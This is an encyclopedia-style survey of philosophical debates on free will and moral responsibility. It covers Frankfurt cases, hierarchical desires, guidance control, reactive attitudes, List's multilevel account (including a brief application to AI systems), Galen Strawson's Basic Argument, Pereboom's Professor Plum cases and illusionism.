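Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, rejected the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done something else. Many philosophers thought we excuse the compulsive liar and the chairman whose daughter was in danger because the liar could not have done otherwise and neither, in effect, could the chairman. Frankfurt denied that this is why we excuse them.

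Frankfurt imagines that Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. Jones might be so stubborn that he always carries out his decisions, in which case the threat makes no difference. He might panic, forget his decision and act from terror alone. Or he might take the threat seriously and be ready to give in, but still act only on his original reasons. Frankfurt excuses the panicking Jones for his action, though not necessarily for his earlier decision. He does not excuse the Jones who was ready to give in but acted on his own reasons, even though the threat would have made him do the same thing anyway. By this reasoning, a chairman who had already decided to lie to keep his position, and lied for that reason, would not be excused by a threat he received an hour before the meeting.

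Jones could arguably have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers to keep this hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour of it and carry it out. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, which could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with the brain. In a version from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will switch on at the first sign of the wrong decision. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so the device never switches on.

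Frankfurt thinks Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones could not have done otherwise. Without the device, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Because the device does not help explain what he did, it should not affect whether we blame him. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, the argument is aimed at the claim that merely lacking an alternative is enough to excuse someone. It does not show that alternatives never matter or that coercion never excuses.

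Frankfurt proposes instead that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Suppose determinism is true and rules out alternatives. The unpressured chairman then lies, in a sense, because he could do nothing else, but he also lies because he really wants to keep his position, so Frankfurt's principle does not excuse him.

Critics of the example reply that Jones still has an alternative. He could have begun to decide the other way, and then he would have acted because of Black and not on his own. Frankfurt concedes that whether Jones acts on his own is in a way up to him. John Martin Fischer has called such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they could make anyone responsible. If the sign Black watches for is an involuntary twitch, it is hard to see how being able to twitch could make Jones responsible. The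 critics can answer that we blame Jones for deciding on his own, which he could have avoided.

Robert Kane, Carl Ginet and David Widerker each raised a sharper objection, in the form of a dilemma. Black has to know what Jones is about to decide, so he relies on some earlier sign. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that the decision was already determined before Jones made it, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign is only a good indication, Jones still has an alternative, because he can decide the other way after giving the sign, when it is too late for Black to act.

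Frankfurt anticipates part of this in a footnote. Suppose Jones's face has always twitched before he decided on one option and never before he decided on the other. Black can use the twitch to predict the decision. This requires a causal connection between the two, but nothing earlier need have determined whether Jones would twitch, so the example does not require determinism to be true of the whole world. It doesn't fully answer the dilemma, because a libertarian can say that the choice was open until the twitch and closed after it.

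In 1998, Alfred Mele and David Robb replied with a case that does without the sign. Black starts a hidden process in a man's brain that will make him decide to steal a car at a certain moment, unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment. The process does not monitor him. His own deliberation is undetermined, and it ends in a decision to steal at that very moment. Even so, he could not have avoided that decision. The difficulty is that if his deliberation had been about to end in a decision not to steal, the process would have had to override it without having influenced it before then. Mele and Robb think this is possible, and their critics doubt it.

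Some compatibilists defend the principle that Frankfurt attacks. Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, who treat abilities as dispositions, hold that Jones was able to do otherwise because his capacity to choose was intact and Black would only have interfered with his use of it. Fischer thinks such a capacity is relevant to the control Jones had over what he did, but did not give him the freedom to do anything else.

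The dispute has no clear winner, but even if Frankfurt is right about Jones, he has not shown that responsibility is compatible with determinism, as Fischer (1982) pointed out in *Responsibility and Control*. We ignore Black's device because it plays no part in causing Jones's action, whereas in a deterministic world the remote past causes everything Jones does. An incompatibilist can therefore accept the example and say that determinism threatens responsibility in another way, by making something outside Jones the true source of his action. To answer this objection, a compatibilist needs to say what makes an action a person's own.

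### Desires about desires

Frankfurt tried to do this in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A desire to eat cake or go to the cinema is a first-order desire. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have other desires. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand them better, but does not want to act on it. A dieter who wishes her desire for health were stronger than her desire for sugar goes further, because she wants the desire for health to move her to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone her will, and a desire that a particular desire be her will a second-order volition.

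Frankfurt thinks that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. He calls creatures without them "wantons", and counts all non-human animals, young children and some adults among them. According to Pomona College's notes on the essay, a wanton may be rational and have conflicting desires, but does not care which one prevails.

In Frankfurt's view, someone acts of her own free will if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her. He illustrates this with two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the craving. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving, and when he does, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, although he could not have done anything else. He does not have *freedom of the will*, because the craving would have moved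 him even if he had wanted it not to. But Frankfurt thinks responsibility requires only that someone act of his own free will, so the willing addict can be responsible for taking the drug.

This account handles the compulsive liar well. If he hates his habit and struggles against it, he resembles the unwilling addict and we should excuse him. If he relishes it, he resembles the willing one. The account is less successful with the other two. The father who lies to save his daughter probably wants to be moved by fear for her, so he lies of his own free will. We can accept that and excuse him because he had an excellent reason, not because he lost control. The chairman who lies to keep his position is a harder case. If he is a cheerful cynic, he acts of his own free will. But suppose he is ashamed of his ambition and wishes that his honesty had won. Nothing compelled him, and most people would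 blame him, yet he acted on a desire he did not want to act on. The account would therefore excuse him, along with every other liar who disapproves of himself, which is too generous.

Gary Watson raised another objection in 1975. The unwilling addict's craving is supposed to be alien to him because he has a second-order volition against it. But he might also feel alienated from that volition, and then we seem to need a third-order desire to say which side he is on, and so on. Frankfurt suggested that the series can stop when a person identifies himself decisively with one desire. That seems right as a description, but then the identification determines which desire is his own, and it is not clear why identification has to involve higher-order desires. Higher-order desires are also not always a better guide to what someone is really like. Suppose a man whose father taught him to despise softness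 wants to be moved by loyalty to the family firm, but his conscience gets the better of him and he tells the truth. Few of us would say that something foreign to him forced him to tell it.

Where these desires come from also seems to matter. The willing addict may welcome his craving only because years of drug use have damaged his judgement, or a hypnotist may have implanted both the craving and the approval. Frankfurt considers only how a person's desires fit together when he acts, not how he came to have them. Incompatibilists use manipulation cases like the hypnotist's to argue that a deterministic history undermines free will just as manipulation does.

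### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book gives an account of responsibility that includes a person's history. Fischer explains the kind of control it requires with the example of a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. The learner steers right and the instructor lets her, but he would have steered right himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. She lacks what Fischer calls regulative control, because she could not have made the car go left, but she has what he calls guidance control, because she did guide it to the right. He and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, which we could have even if determinism took away all our alternatives.

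On their account, a person has guidance control if her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds suitably to reasons. By "mechanism" they mean the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. They test the mechanism rather than the whole person because of cases like Jones's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo, and he would have been glad to switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix had come into the studio and asked him to. But suppose Jerry Garcia, in the role of Black, was ready to make him keep playing the banjo. Then Zappa would not have switched, whatever anyone asked, so he seems not to respond to reasons at all, even though Garcia never intervened. To find out whether Zappa controlled his playing, we should leave Garcia out and see whether the process that actually produced it would have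 led him to switch for Hendrix.

Leaving Garcia out is reasonable because he had no part in what happened. In other cases it is harder to say what the mechanism is, and Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for deciding when two processes count as the same mechanism. Carolina Sartorio argued in 2016 that we do not need mechanisms. In her view, the actual causes of Zappa's playing include the absence of a request from Hendrix, so Zappa's responsiveness to reasons is already part of the actual causal history.

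Fischer and Ravizza also have to say how often the mechanism must respond to reasons. It need not lead the person to do otherwise whenever there is sufficient reason to. The chairman who lied to keep his position had sufficient reason to tell the truth, and we blame him for his weakness in not doing so. But it is not enough that some possible reason would have changed the person's behaviour, since that would be true of a madman who would tell the truth only if his questioner wore a green tie.

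Their solution is to set different standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular pattern that other people can understand. But it is enough that, with that mechanism operating, the person would act on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise. They justify this lower standard by arguing that a mechanism that can react to one reason for doing otherwise can react to any.

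The unpressured chairman has guidance control on this test, because he knew he ought to be honest and would have been if an auditor had been sitting in the front row. His shame makes no difference, which is an improvement on Frankfurt's account. The father also has guidance control, because he lied in response to a very good reason and would have told the truth if the stranger had withdrawn the threat. Fischer and Ravizza therefore separate responsibility from blameworthiness. The father is answerable for the lie and can explain it, but he does not deserve blame. The compulsive liar lacks guidance control if no reason would have made him tell the truth.

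It is less clear whether someone is responsible when only an extreme reason would have changed what he did. Mele objects with the case of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he will not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if the house caught fire. He recognises his reasons and would act on one of them, so Fischer and Ravizza's account seems to make him responsible for missing the wedding. They could reply that the fire would set off a different mechanism, but then they need a way to tell mechanisms apart without already knowing who is responsible. Their claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any looks false of phobias, and probably of compulsive lying too.

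The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own deals with cases in which someone else supplied it. Suppose scientists secretly install a process in the chairman's brain that weighs reasons sensibly and leads him to lie. The process responds to reasons, but it is not his. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person makes a mechanism his own by taking responsibility for it. He normally does this while growing up, as he learns that his choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame him for them, and bases this view of himself appropriately on the evidence. Once he has taken responsibility for acting on ordinary deliberation, he owns the actions that later come from it. The chairman has never taken responsibility for the scientists' process, so he does not own what it makes him do.

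Fischer and Ravizza's account answers Frankfurt's critics on one point, because it takes a person's history into account, but it makes responsibility depend on what a person believes about himself. A chairman who read enough philosophy to become sincerely convinced that nobody is ever a fair target of blame would apparently stop being a fair target himself. Andrew Eshleman's 2001 paper "Being Is Not Believing" makes this objection. A sufficiently thorough scientist could also install the process in the chairman together with a lifetime of apparent evidence that it was his own. Fischer and Ravizza would then have to explain why that history excuses him but a deterministic history does not.

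### Resentment and the objective attitude

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes what we do when we hold someone responsible. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it only if it was contempt. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. They respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. We feel indignation when someone else is treated with ill will or indifference, and guilt when we have treated others that way.

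Strawson notes that we give up resentment for two kinds of reason. We may learn that the person didn't know what he was doing, that someone pushed him, or that it was "the only way". Then we no longer think the injury expressed ill will, but we still see him as a responsible adult. Or we may learn that he is a small child, deeply disturbed, or acting from compulsion. Then we tend to stop seeing him as someone to resent. We adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or avoid him. We may still pity or fear him, but we cannot really quarrel with him.

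The members of the society would resent the chairman who lied to keep his position, because he cared more about it than about them. Once they heard that a stranger had threatened another chairman's daughter, their anger would move from the father to the stranger, and they would go on treating the father as a colleague. They would keep the third chairman, a compulsive liar, away from the accounts and perhaps suggest that he see a doctor.

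Strawson then asks whether determinism could give us a reason to take the objective attitude to everyone. It does not imply that people always act in ignorance or by accident, or that nobody ever bears anyone ill will. The absence of ill will, he remarks, would follow from universal goodwill, not from determinism. Nor does determinism imply that everyone is psychologically abnormal. And when we take the objective attitude towards someone who is deranged, we do so because he cannot take part in ordinary relationships, not because we have concluded that his behaviour is determined.

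We can take the objective attitude to normal people for a while, out of curiosity or as a relief from the strains of dealing with them. Strawson thinks it is practically inconceivable that a theoretical belief could make us take it to everyone all the time, because that would end friendship and love as we know them. He adds that if we could choose, the rational choice would depend on what human life stood to gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true. He compares our commitment to attitudes such as resentment and love with our commitment to learning from experience. We can criticise particular feelings of resentment, as we can criticise particular predictions, but he thinks the whole framework neither needs nor allows a justification from outside.

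Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, points out that Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction. In one passage, he argues that no consistent thesis could imply that everyone is abnormal. She therefore finds two readings of Strawson insufficient. On the first, which is common, his main point is that we are psychologically unable to give up resentment. That would be a weak defence, since people may also be unable to give up a prejudice. On the second, nobody can use ideas that belong to a practice to question the whole of it.

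This is true of the word "abnormal", but we excuse the compulsive liar because he lacks a capacity, not because he is unusual. If an epidemic took that capacity from everybody, we should excuse everybody. Incompatibilists think determinism shows that we all lack a capacity that blame requires. Strawson can answer that in practice we look for the capacity to take part in ordinary relationships, which most people plainly have, whatever physicists discover. That is a strong answer to the suggestion that determinism would turn us all into patients, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that people can be good friends and colleagues and still not deserve to suffer for what they do.

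Watson and R. Jay Wallace both build on Strawson. Watson treats blame as part of a moral conversation, which makes sense only if the person blamed can take part in it. Wallace asks when it is fair to hold people to moral demands, and works out from this which abilities they need. Both accounts bring back the question of what a person was able to do, which Strawson had hoped to avoid.

### Alternatives at the level of agents

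Susan Wolf gives an unusual answer to that question in a 1990 book. She thinks blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. If the chairman is so honest that he cannot bring himself to lie, we admire him, and an ability to act badly would add nothing to his freedom. But if he cannot tell the truth, it is unreasonable to blame him for lying. Wolf therefore has to show that a blameworthy person in a deterministic world could have done otherwise. She argues that even if the physical facts determine what we do, it does not follow that our psychology does.

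Christian List has developed a similar idea in detail. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, accepts much of what incompatibilists say that free will requires. He holds that a being has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
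- **Causal control:** its intentions and other mental states cause its actions.

List thinks compatibilists water down the idea of free will when they drop the second condition or reduce it to a claim about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. In his view, even Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church, had the real alternative of recanting, though only by abandoning his values.

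List's case for the three conditions rests on the sciences of human behaviour. If you ask one taxi driver to take you to Victoria and another to take you to King's Cross, you can easily explain each journey by saying that the driver understood you and intended to take you there. Explaining what the two journeys have in common by tracing every particle in the drivers and their cars would be practically impossible. Economists, historians and psychologists likewise explain what people do by treating them as agents who choose among options. List argues that we are entitled to think something is real if our best explanations need it and it fits with the rest of science. For example, we accept that unemployment is real even though it does not appear in quantum mechanics.

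List takes causal control to mean that the mental state makes the difference to the action. If you raise your arm to vote, you would not have raised it without the intention, and you would have raised it in similar circumstances with the intention. The exact state of your neurons is a worse candidate for the cause, because you would still have raised your arm if a few of them had fired differently.

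Alternative possibilities are the harder part, since determinism seems to rule them out. In reply, List argues that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. Suppose the chairman is torn at eight o'clock between lying and resigning. Many arrangements of his neurons could amount to that state of mind. Suppose also that the laws of nature lead from one of these arrangements to a lie and from another to a resignation. The neurons behave deterministically, but the same state of mind can lead to either act, so the chairman's psychological state does not determine what he will do. List concludes that the psychological level is the right one for questions about people, and that at this level the chairman has two possible futures.

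The obvious objection is that the chairman is either in *n*₁ or in *n*₂. If he is in *n*₁, he is going to lie, and the second future seems possible only because we have left out some of the facts. List answers that psychological indeterminism is defined by what follows from psychological states, so adding facts about neurons changes the subject instead of correcting a mistake. He also denies that the physical level must settle whether the world is deterministic overall. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that there could be an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, with no lowest level.

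Incompatibilists will say that List is the one who has changed the subject. They want to know whether the chairman, exactly as he was, could have told the truth, and List tells them that a man in the same state of mind could have. That is close to the result of a loose rewind, which restores the chairman's thoughts and feelings but lets the fine details of his brain vary. The higher-level description may be real and still not be the one that matters for blame. A coin in a deterministic world also has two possible futures if we describe it only as a fair coin in the air. List rightly points out that a coin is not an agent, but then the chairman differs from the coin because he has goals and controls his actions, and his open future adds nothing to that difference.

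The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two related problems. The chairman has no power over the laws that connect his brain states to his mental states, so it is unclear how he gains any power over which future he gets. And if the same mental state can lead to either a lie or a resignation, depending on which neurons happen to realise it, the outcome looks like luck.

List replies to the charge of randomness that options are different from chances. Economists distinguish what someone could choose from what he will choose, often for good reasons, and they do not treat him as a randomising device. They also distinguish the options he has from those he notices, so they do not regard his options as merely imagined. This describes economics fairly but fits poorly with the example of the neurons. An economist may list resigning among the chairman's options even if the chairman's beliefs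 and preferences determine that he will lie. In that case his state of mind does not leave both futures open, and resigning is an option only in the sense that he would have resigned if he had preferred to. That is close to the kind of alternative that List set out to improve on.

The three conditions do better at explaining who has control. The chairman who lies to keep his position meets all of them, and so does the father, whom we excuse because of his reasons. A compulsive liar who lies even while intending to tell the truth lacks causal control, because his intentions make no difference to what he says. But if the compulsion works by giving him the intention to lie, he passes List's test for causal control, and we need something like Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness to reasons to explain what has gone wrong.

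List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the same conditions to artificial intelligence. He argues that whether a system has free will depends on whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that chooses among options and controls what it does, not on whether its algorithms are deterministic or its behaviour predictable. He would not ascribe free will to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, because we can explain what they do just as well by treating them as mechanisms. A system could qualify if it were so complex that such explanations became practically impossible and we had to explain its behaviour by its goals and representations. List leaves open whether any current system does. Free will in his sense requires neither consciousness nor moral understanding, so a system that had it would not thereby be morally responsible. Those who think his account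 gives humans too weak a form of alternative possibilities will think the same about machines, but their objection is to his account of free will, not to applying it to machines.

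## Views on which no one has free will

Most compatibilists and libertarians think that people have control over their choices, though the two groups disagree about what gives them that control. Free will sceptics think that nobody has the kind of control that blame requires. The traditional version of this view is hard determinism, which Baron d'Holbach stated bluntly in *The System of Nature* (1770).

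D'Holbach wrote that nature lays down each person's life as a line from which he cannot swerve. He held that the will is a state of the brain and that the strongest motive always moves it. A man with a raging thirst cannot help wanting to drink from a fountain. If someone tells him that the water is poisoned, he holds back, but he is still not free, because the desire to stay alive that drew him to the water now keeps him from it. If he drinks anyway, his thirst is again the stronger motive. When he deliberates, his brain goes back and forth between motives until one becomes stronger. D'Holbach accepted that a debauched man may reform, but only if he acquires new motives strong enough to overcome the old ones.

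The example shows that we can explain whatever the man does by his motives, but not that anything settled beforehand which motive he would act on. If we find out which motive was strongest only by seeing what he does, every possible outcome fits the theory. D'Holbach's view rested on his conviction that human beings are wholly part of nature and that nature follows "fixed, eternal, and immutable laws".

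Few philosophers now base their scepticism about free will on determinism, largely because many people think the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics undermines determinism or at least makes it doubtful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018). Determinism still has defenders. Ted Honderich argues that even if there is chance among particles, our choices and the ordinary chemistry of our brains are still determined, which he calls "determinism-where-it-matters". The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in his book *Determined* that the sciences, taken together, leave no room for free will. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thinks Sapolsky's evidence can shake a reader's confidence in free will, but is much less impressed by the book as philosophy.

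A sceptic who relies on determinism has no argument left if physicists find that determinism is false. Most present-day sceptics therefore argue that we lack free will whether or not determinism is true.

### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, offers an argument of this kind, which he calls the Basic Argument. (He is the son of P. F. Strawson, whose defence of resentment points the other way.) In its shortest form, nothing can be the cause of itself, but people would have to be the causes of themselves, at least in some mental respects, to be truly responsible for what they do. Applied to the chairman who lies to keep his position, the longer version runs roughly as follows:

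1. The chairman lies because of how he is, mentally speaking. He has certain ambitions, fears and values.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for the lie, he must be ultimately responsible for how he is, at least in some of these respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for that, he must have consciously chosen to be this way and succeeded in making himself so.
4. But he could make such a choice only if he already had some values or preferences to guide it.
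5. So he must also be ultimately responsible for those earlier values. He must have chosen them too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices. So the chairman is not ultimately responsible for how he is, and therefore not for the lie.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. The chairman might take up a discipline that makes him braver. But whether he tries, and how well he succeeds, depends on what heredity and experience have already made him. Chance might also play a part, but Strawson thinks it absurd to suppose that random factors, for which the chairman is not responsible, could help to make him responsible for anything.

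The conclusion concerns a very strong kind of responsibility, which Strawson explains with the story of heaven and hell. If we are responsible in this sense, it at least makes sense that some people might justly suffer in hell for ever while others enjoy heaven. One need not believe the story to understand the idea. He thinks ordinary choices lead us to believe we are responsible in this way. In his example, you are on your way to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. It seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you, and Strawson says it will still seem so even if you accept his argument. He reports that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years.

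Compatibilists reject step 2. They hold that the chairman is responsible if he lied without compulsion and was able to understand and respond to the reasons against lying, however he came to be ambitious. Strawson grants that this kind of freedom exists. In an encyclopedia entry reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, he says that even the pilots of a hijacked plane usually have it, since they stay calm and choose to comply. But he doesn't see how it could make punishment just. On his view, punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

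Many compatibilists admit that nobody has the responsibility Strawson describes, but think it too extreme to matter. They have a point, because the chairman might deserve an unpleasant evening for lying without deserving anything like hell. But the sceptic can ask about a milder kind of responsibility. Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris ask us to imagine an all-knowing judge who deals with people after they have died, when rewards and punishments can no longer do any good. Would the judge have any reason to treat the chairman even slightly worse than an honest predecessor? A compatibilist who believes in basic desert should say yes, and must then explain why step 2 is false even for this milder responsibility.

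Libertarians disagree about which step to reject. Robert Kane accepts step 2 but thinks that self-forming choices can end the regress. On his view, the businesswoman's motives influence her choice between helping the victim and going to her meeting but don't determine it, so she can be responsible for the result without having chosen those motives. Strawson replies that if her efforts improve her character, and their success is partly undetermined, she seems merely to have been lucky. He adds that if responsibility required indeterminism, nobody could know whether anyone had ever been responsible, because determinism is unfalsifiable.

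Randolph Clarke, in his work on agent causation, rejects step 2 instead. He denies that an action can be up to someone only if her mental state is also up to her. Mele similarly says that accounts of free action are often meant to explain exactly how a person can have a choice about what she does when she has none about how she is. Defenders of the Basic Argument find it very hard to believe that someone could be responsible for an action when none of the factors behind it were up to her.

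The argument therefore depends heavily on whether step 2 is as obvious as it looks. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some parts of common sense support the idea that we must create ourselves to be responsible, while others contradict it. That seems right. When we learn that a cruel man had a cruel childhood, we are inclined to excuse him, as step 2 suggests. But we also admire someone for her kindness without asking whether she chose to be kind, and we would think no less of her if she had always been kind. Strawson needs more than our inclination to excuse the cruel man to show that this admiration is a mistake.

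### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom thinks that a person can be blameworthy without having had a relevant alternative, so his argument against compatibilism does not rely on the Consequence Argument. His example of such a person is designed to avoid the dilemma that Kane, Ginet and Widerker raised about Black's early warning sign. His argument also does not assume that people must create themselves to be responsible.

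The *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes a case in which Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving them a certain amount of attention, which he is able to do. Even then he might decide to cheat. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him decide to cheat if he became that attentive. He never becomes that attentive, and he cheats. His inattention at any given moment does not determine his decision, since he could become attentive a moment later. He could have escaped blame by setting off the device, but because he had no idea of this, Pereboom thinks that this alternative cannot explain why we blame him. A critic may answer that we blame Joe partly for paying so little attention to morality, which he could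 have avoided.

Pereboom concludes that what matters is where an action comes from, and his argument against compatibilism is about this. Professor Plum decides to murder White for personal advantage, and his decision meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. Selfishness is in character for him, and his desire to kill is not irresistible. He wants to be moved by that desire, as Frankfurt requires. His deliberation responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require, since he would have decided against the murder if he had expected it to cost him more. He also has a general ability to understand and act on moral reasons. Pereboom then varies what causes the decision:

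1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by something like radio. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that this will result in his deciding to kill her. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Plum is like an ordinary human being, except that neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. In his present circumstances, this determines that he decides to kill White.
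3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way, before he was able to prevent or alter the training. In his present circumstances, the character that resulted determines his decision.
4. Plum grew up in normal circumstances in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature determine that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill White.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. It would then be arbitrary to hold him responsible in the second just because more time has passed between the interference and the murder. The third differs from the second only in replacing programming with upbringing, and the fourth differs from the third only in that nobody set out to make Plum selfish. If none of these differences matters, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors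 beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

Someone may object that Plum is excused because the neuroscientists are using him for their own ends. Pereboom answers by replacing them with a machine that came into existence by accident and has the same effect on Plum. Plum still seems not to be responsible, so apparently being used isn't what excuses him, though it may make his case more striking.

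### Two replies to the four cases

Michael McKenna calls the two main ways of answering Pereboom hard-line and soft-line. A hard-line compatibilist accepts that the four cases are alike but says that Plum is responsible in all of them, or at least that it isn't clear that he is not. In his version, McKenna argues that we should begin with ordinary determinism, where it is not clear at the outset that a murderer whose actions are determined escapes responsibility. If the cases are alike, it is not clear that Plum escapes it in the first case either.

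Pereboom replies that people can be undecided about the ordinary case in two ways. Some have concluded that the question has no clear answer and regard the matter as closed. Others are still inquiring and are willing to let further examples change their minds. Pereboom thinks we should be undecided in the second way, and that the story of the button may then give us a reason to decide that determined people are not responsible.

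This fairly describes someone with an open mind, but an inquirer who is open to learning from the first case should also be open to learning from the fourth. Suppose she is fairly sure that an ordinary murderer deserves blame and has never thought that she must first settle whether determinism is true. She might conclude from the similarity of the cases that her reaction to the button was a mistake. The four cases show that two reactions conflict, and many people feel the one about the button more strongly. This is also the main problem for the hard line, since it is difficult to believe that Plum deserves blame a few minutes after somebody has reset his brain by radio.

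Soft-line compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that directly manipulating an agent changes the process that leads to the action, so the result does not count as an exercise of the agent's own intentional agency. If this is right, Plum is not responsible in the first case because he hardly acts at all, and we can't draw conclusions from that case about people whose actions are determined in the usual way.

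The first two cases also differ in whether the manipulation overrides anything. In the first, Plum already had his own way of thinking about White, which would not have led him to kill her, and the button overrode it. Pereboom mentions this himself as part of one possible explanation of why Plum isn't responsible. In the second, Plum never existed unprogrammed, just as an ordinary murderer never existed without his genes and parents, so the neuroscientists had nothing to override. A compatibilist can therefore say that manipulation excuses a person when it replaces their own way of thinking, and that nothing similar happens to an ordinary person under determinism.

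This weakens the step from the first case to the second, but the second case still has some force, because many people would hesitate to blame a man whom scientists had designed from birth to become a murderer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general worry about the soft line, that a sceptic can usually rewrite the story to include whatever the compatibilist says is missing. If the compatibilist requires Plum to have come to accept responsibility for his character as he grew up, the scientists can program him to do so. The compatibilist needs a condition that an ordinary determined person can meet and no manipulated person could, and nobody has found one that is generally accepted.

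### Why indeterminism would not help

Libertarians can accept everything Pereboom says about Plum, because they already believe that determinism rules out responsibility. To reach scepticism, Pereboom also has to show that we would lack free will in a world that involves chance. He calls his overall position hard incompatibilism.

He rejects event-causal accounts because he thinks they leave nobody to settle a torn decision, and he thinks non-causal accounts fail to provide control as well. That leaves agent causation, which he thinks would provide control but does not fit with physics. Suppose the laws give the physical events involved in a certain class of possible actions a probability of about 0.32 each. Over a large number of cases, those events will almost certainly happen about 32 per cent of the time. But if it is up to each person, as an agent-cause, whether such an event happens,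 it would be an extraordinary coincidence if their free choices always matched that figure. If the laws are deterministic, the coincidence would be greater still, because every free choice would have to match what the laws already required.

An agent-causal libertarian could reply that the 32 per cent partly reflects how strongly people's reasons incline them towards the action. If so, it would be no more surprising for them to choose it about that often than for most hungry people to eat. She would still have to explain what a person's own causal power adds once their reasons have set the probability, which is the difficulty Clarke's combined account faced.

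Pereboom's conclusion is weaker than Strawson's. Strawson thinks ultimate responsibility is impossible. Pereboom thinks undetermined agent-causes would be responsible, so free will as he understands it is possible, but he does not find it credible that we have it. If physicists discovered that human choices regularly departed from the statistical laws of physics, Pereboom's case would fail, but Strawson's would be unaffected.

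Neil Levy combines chance and determinism differently. He distinguishes present luck, which affects a person around the time of a decision, from constitutive luck, which gives her the traits she has. The chairman had bad constitutive luck if he lied because he was a coward, and bad present luck if his character left the matter open and a passing mood led him to lie. A compatibilist might say that he has taken responsibility for his character over the years. Levy answers that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck", because luck of one kind or the other also shaped the earlier decisions through which he did this.

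Levy's definition of luck is narrower than the word suggests. An event is lucky for someone if it matters to her, she has no direct control over it, and it could easily have failed to happen. A trait can also count as lucky because it varies enough among the people she is compared with. If everyone in the chairman's society were a coward, and could not easily have been otherwise, his cowardice would not be bad luck on this definition, though he would have no more control over it. So the argument may depend on his lack of control over his character rather than on luck. If it does, compatibilists will deny that he needs such control, just as they deny step 2 of the Basic Argument.

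### Whether to keep the illusion

Sceptics disagree about whether other people should learn that they lack free will. In d'Holbach's day, some people already feared that if all actions were necessary, society would lose the right to punish those who harmed others, and d'Holbach devoted a chapter to the opinion that his system was dangerous. Saul Smilansky, who agrees with the sceptics that we lack libertarian free will, takes such fears seriously. He holds that most people believe moral responsibility requires this sort of freedom, and that just reward and punishment require moral responsibility. In his view, if people discovered that they lacked this freedom, many would feel "acute psychological discomfort" and morality would be in danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the resulting policy, known as illusionism, is that we should leave people's belief in free will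 alone, and those who have lost it should keep the truth to themselves.

Most people already believe the illusion that Smilansky wants to preserve, so he does not need to invent or spread it. But his policy is awkward to defend in public, because everyone he persuades that the illusion is valuable learns that it is an illusion. It also may not need protecting. Strawson thinks that the sense of being truly responsible survives in everyday life even after someone accepts that the Basic Argument is valid, and that it may be a very good thing that we cannot lose it. If he is right, learning the truth would do less harm than Smilansky fears, but also less good than other sceptics hope.

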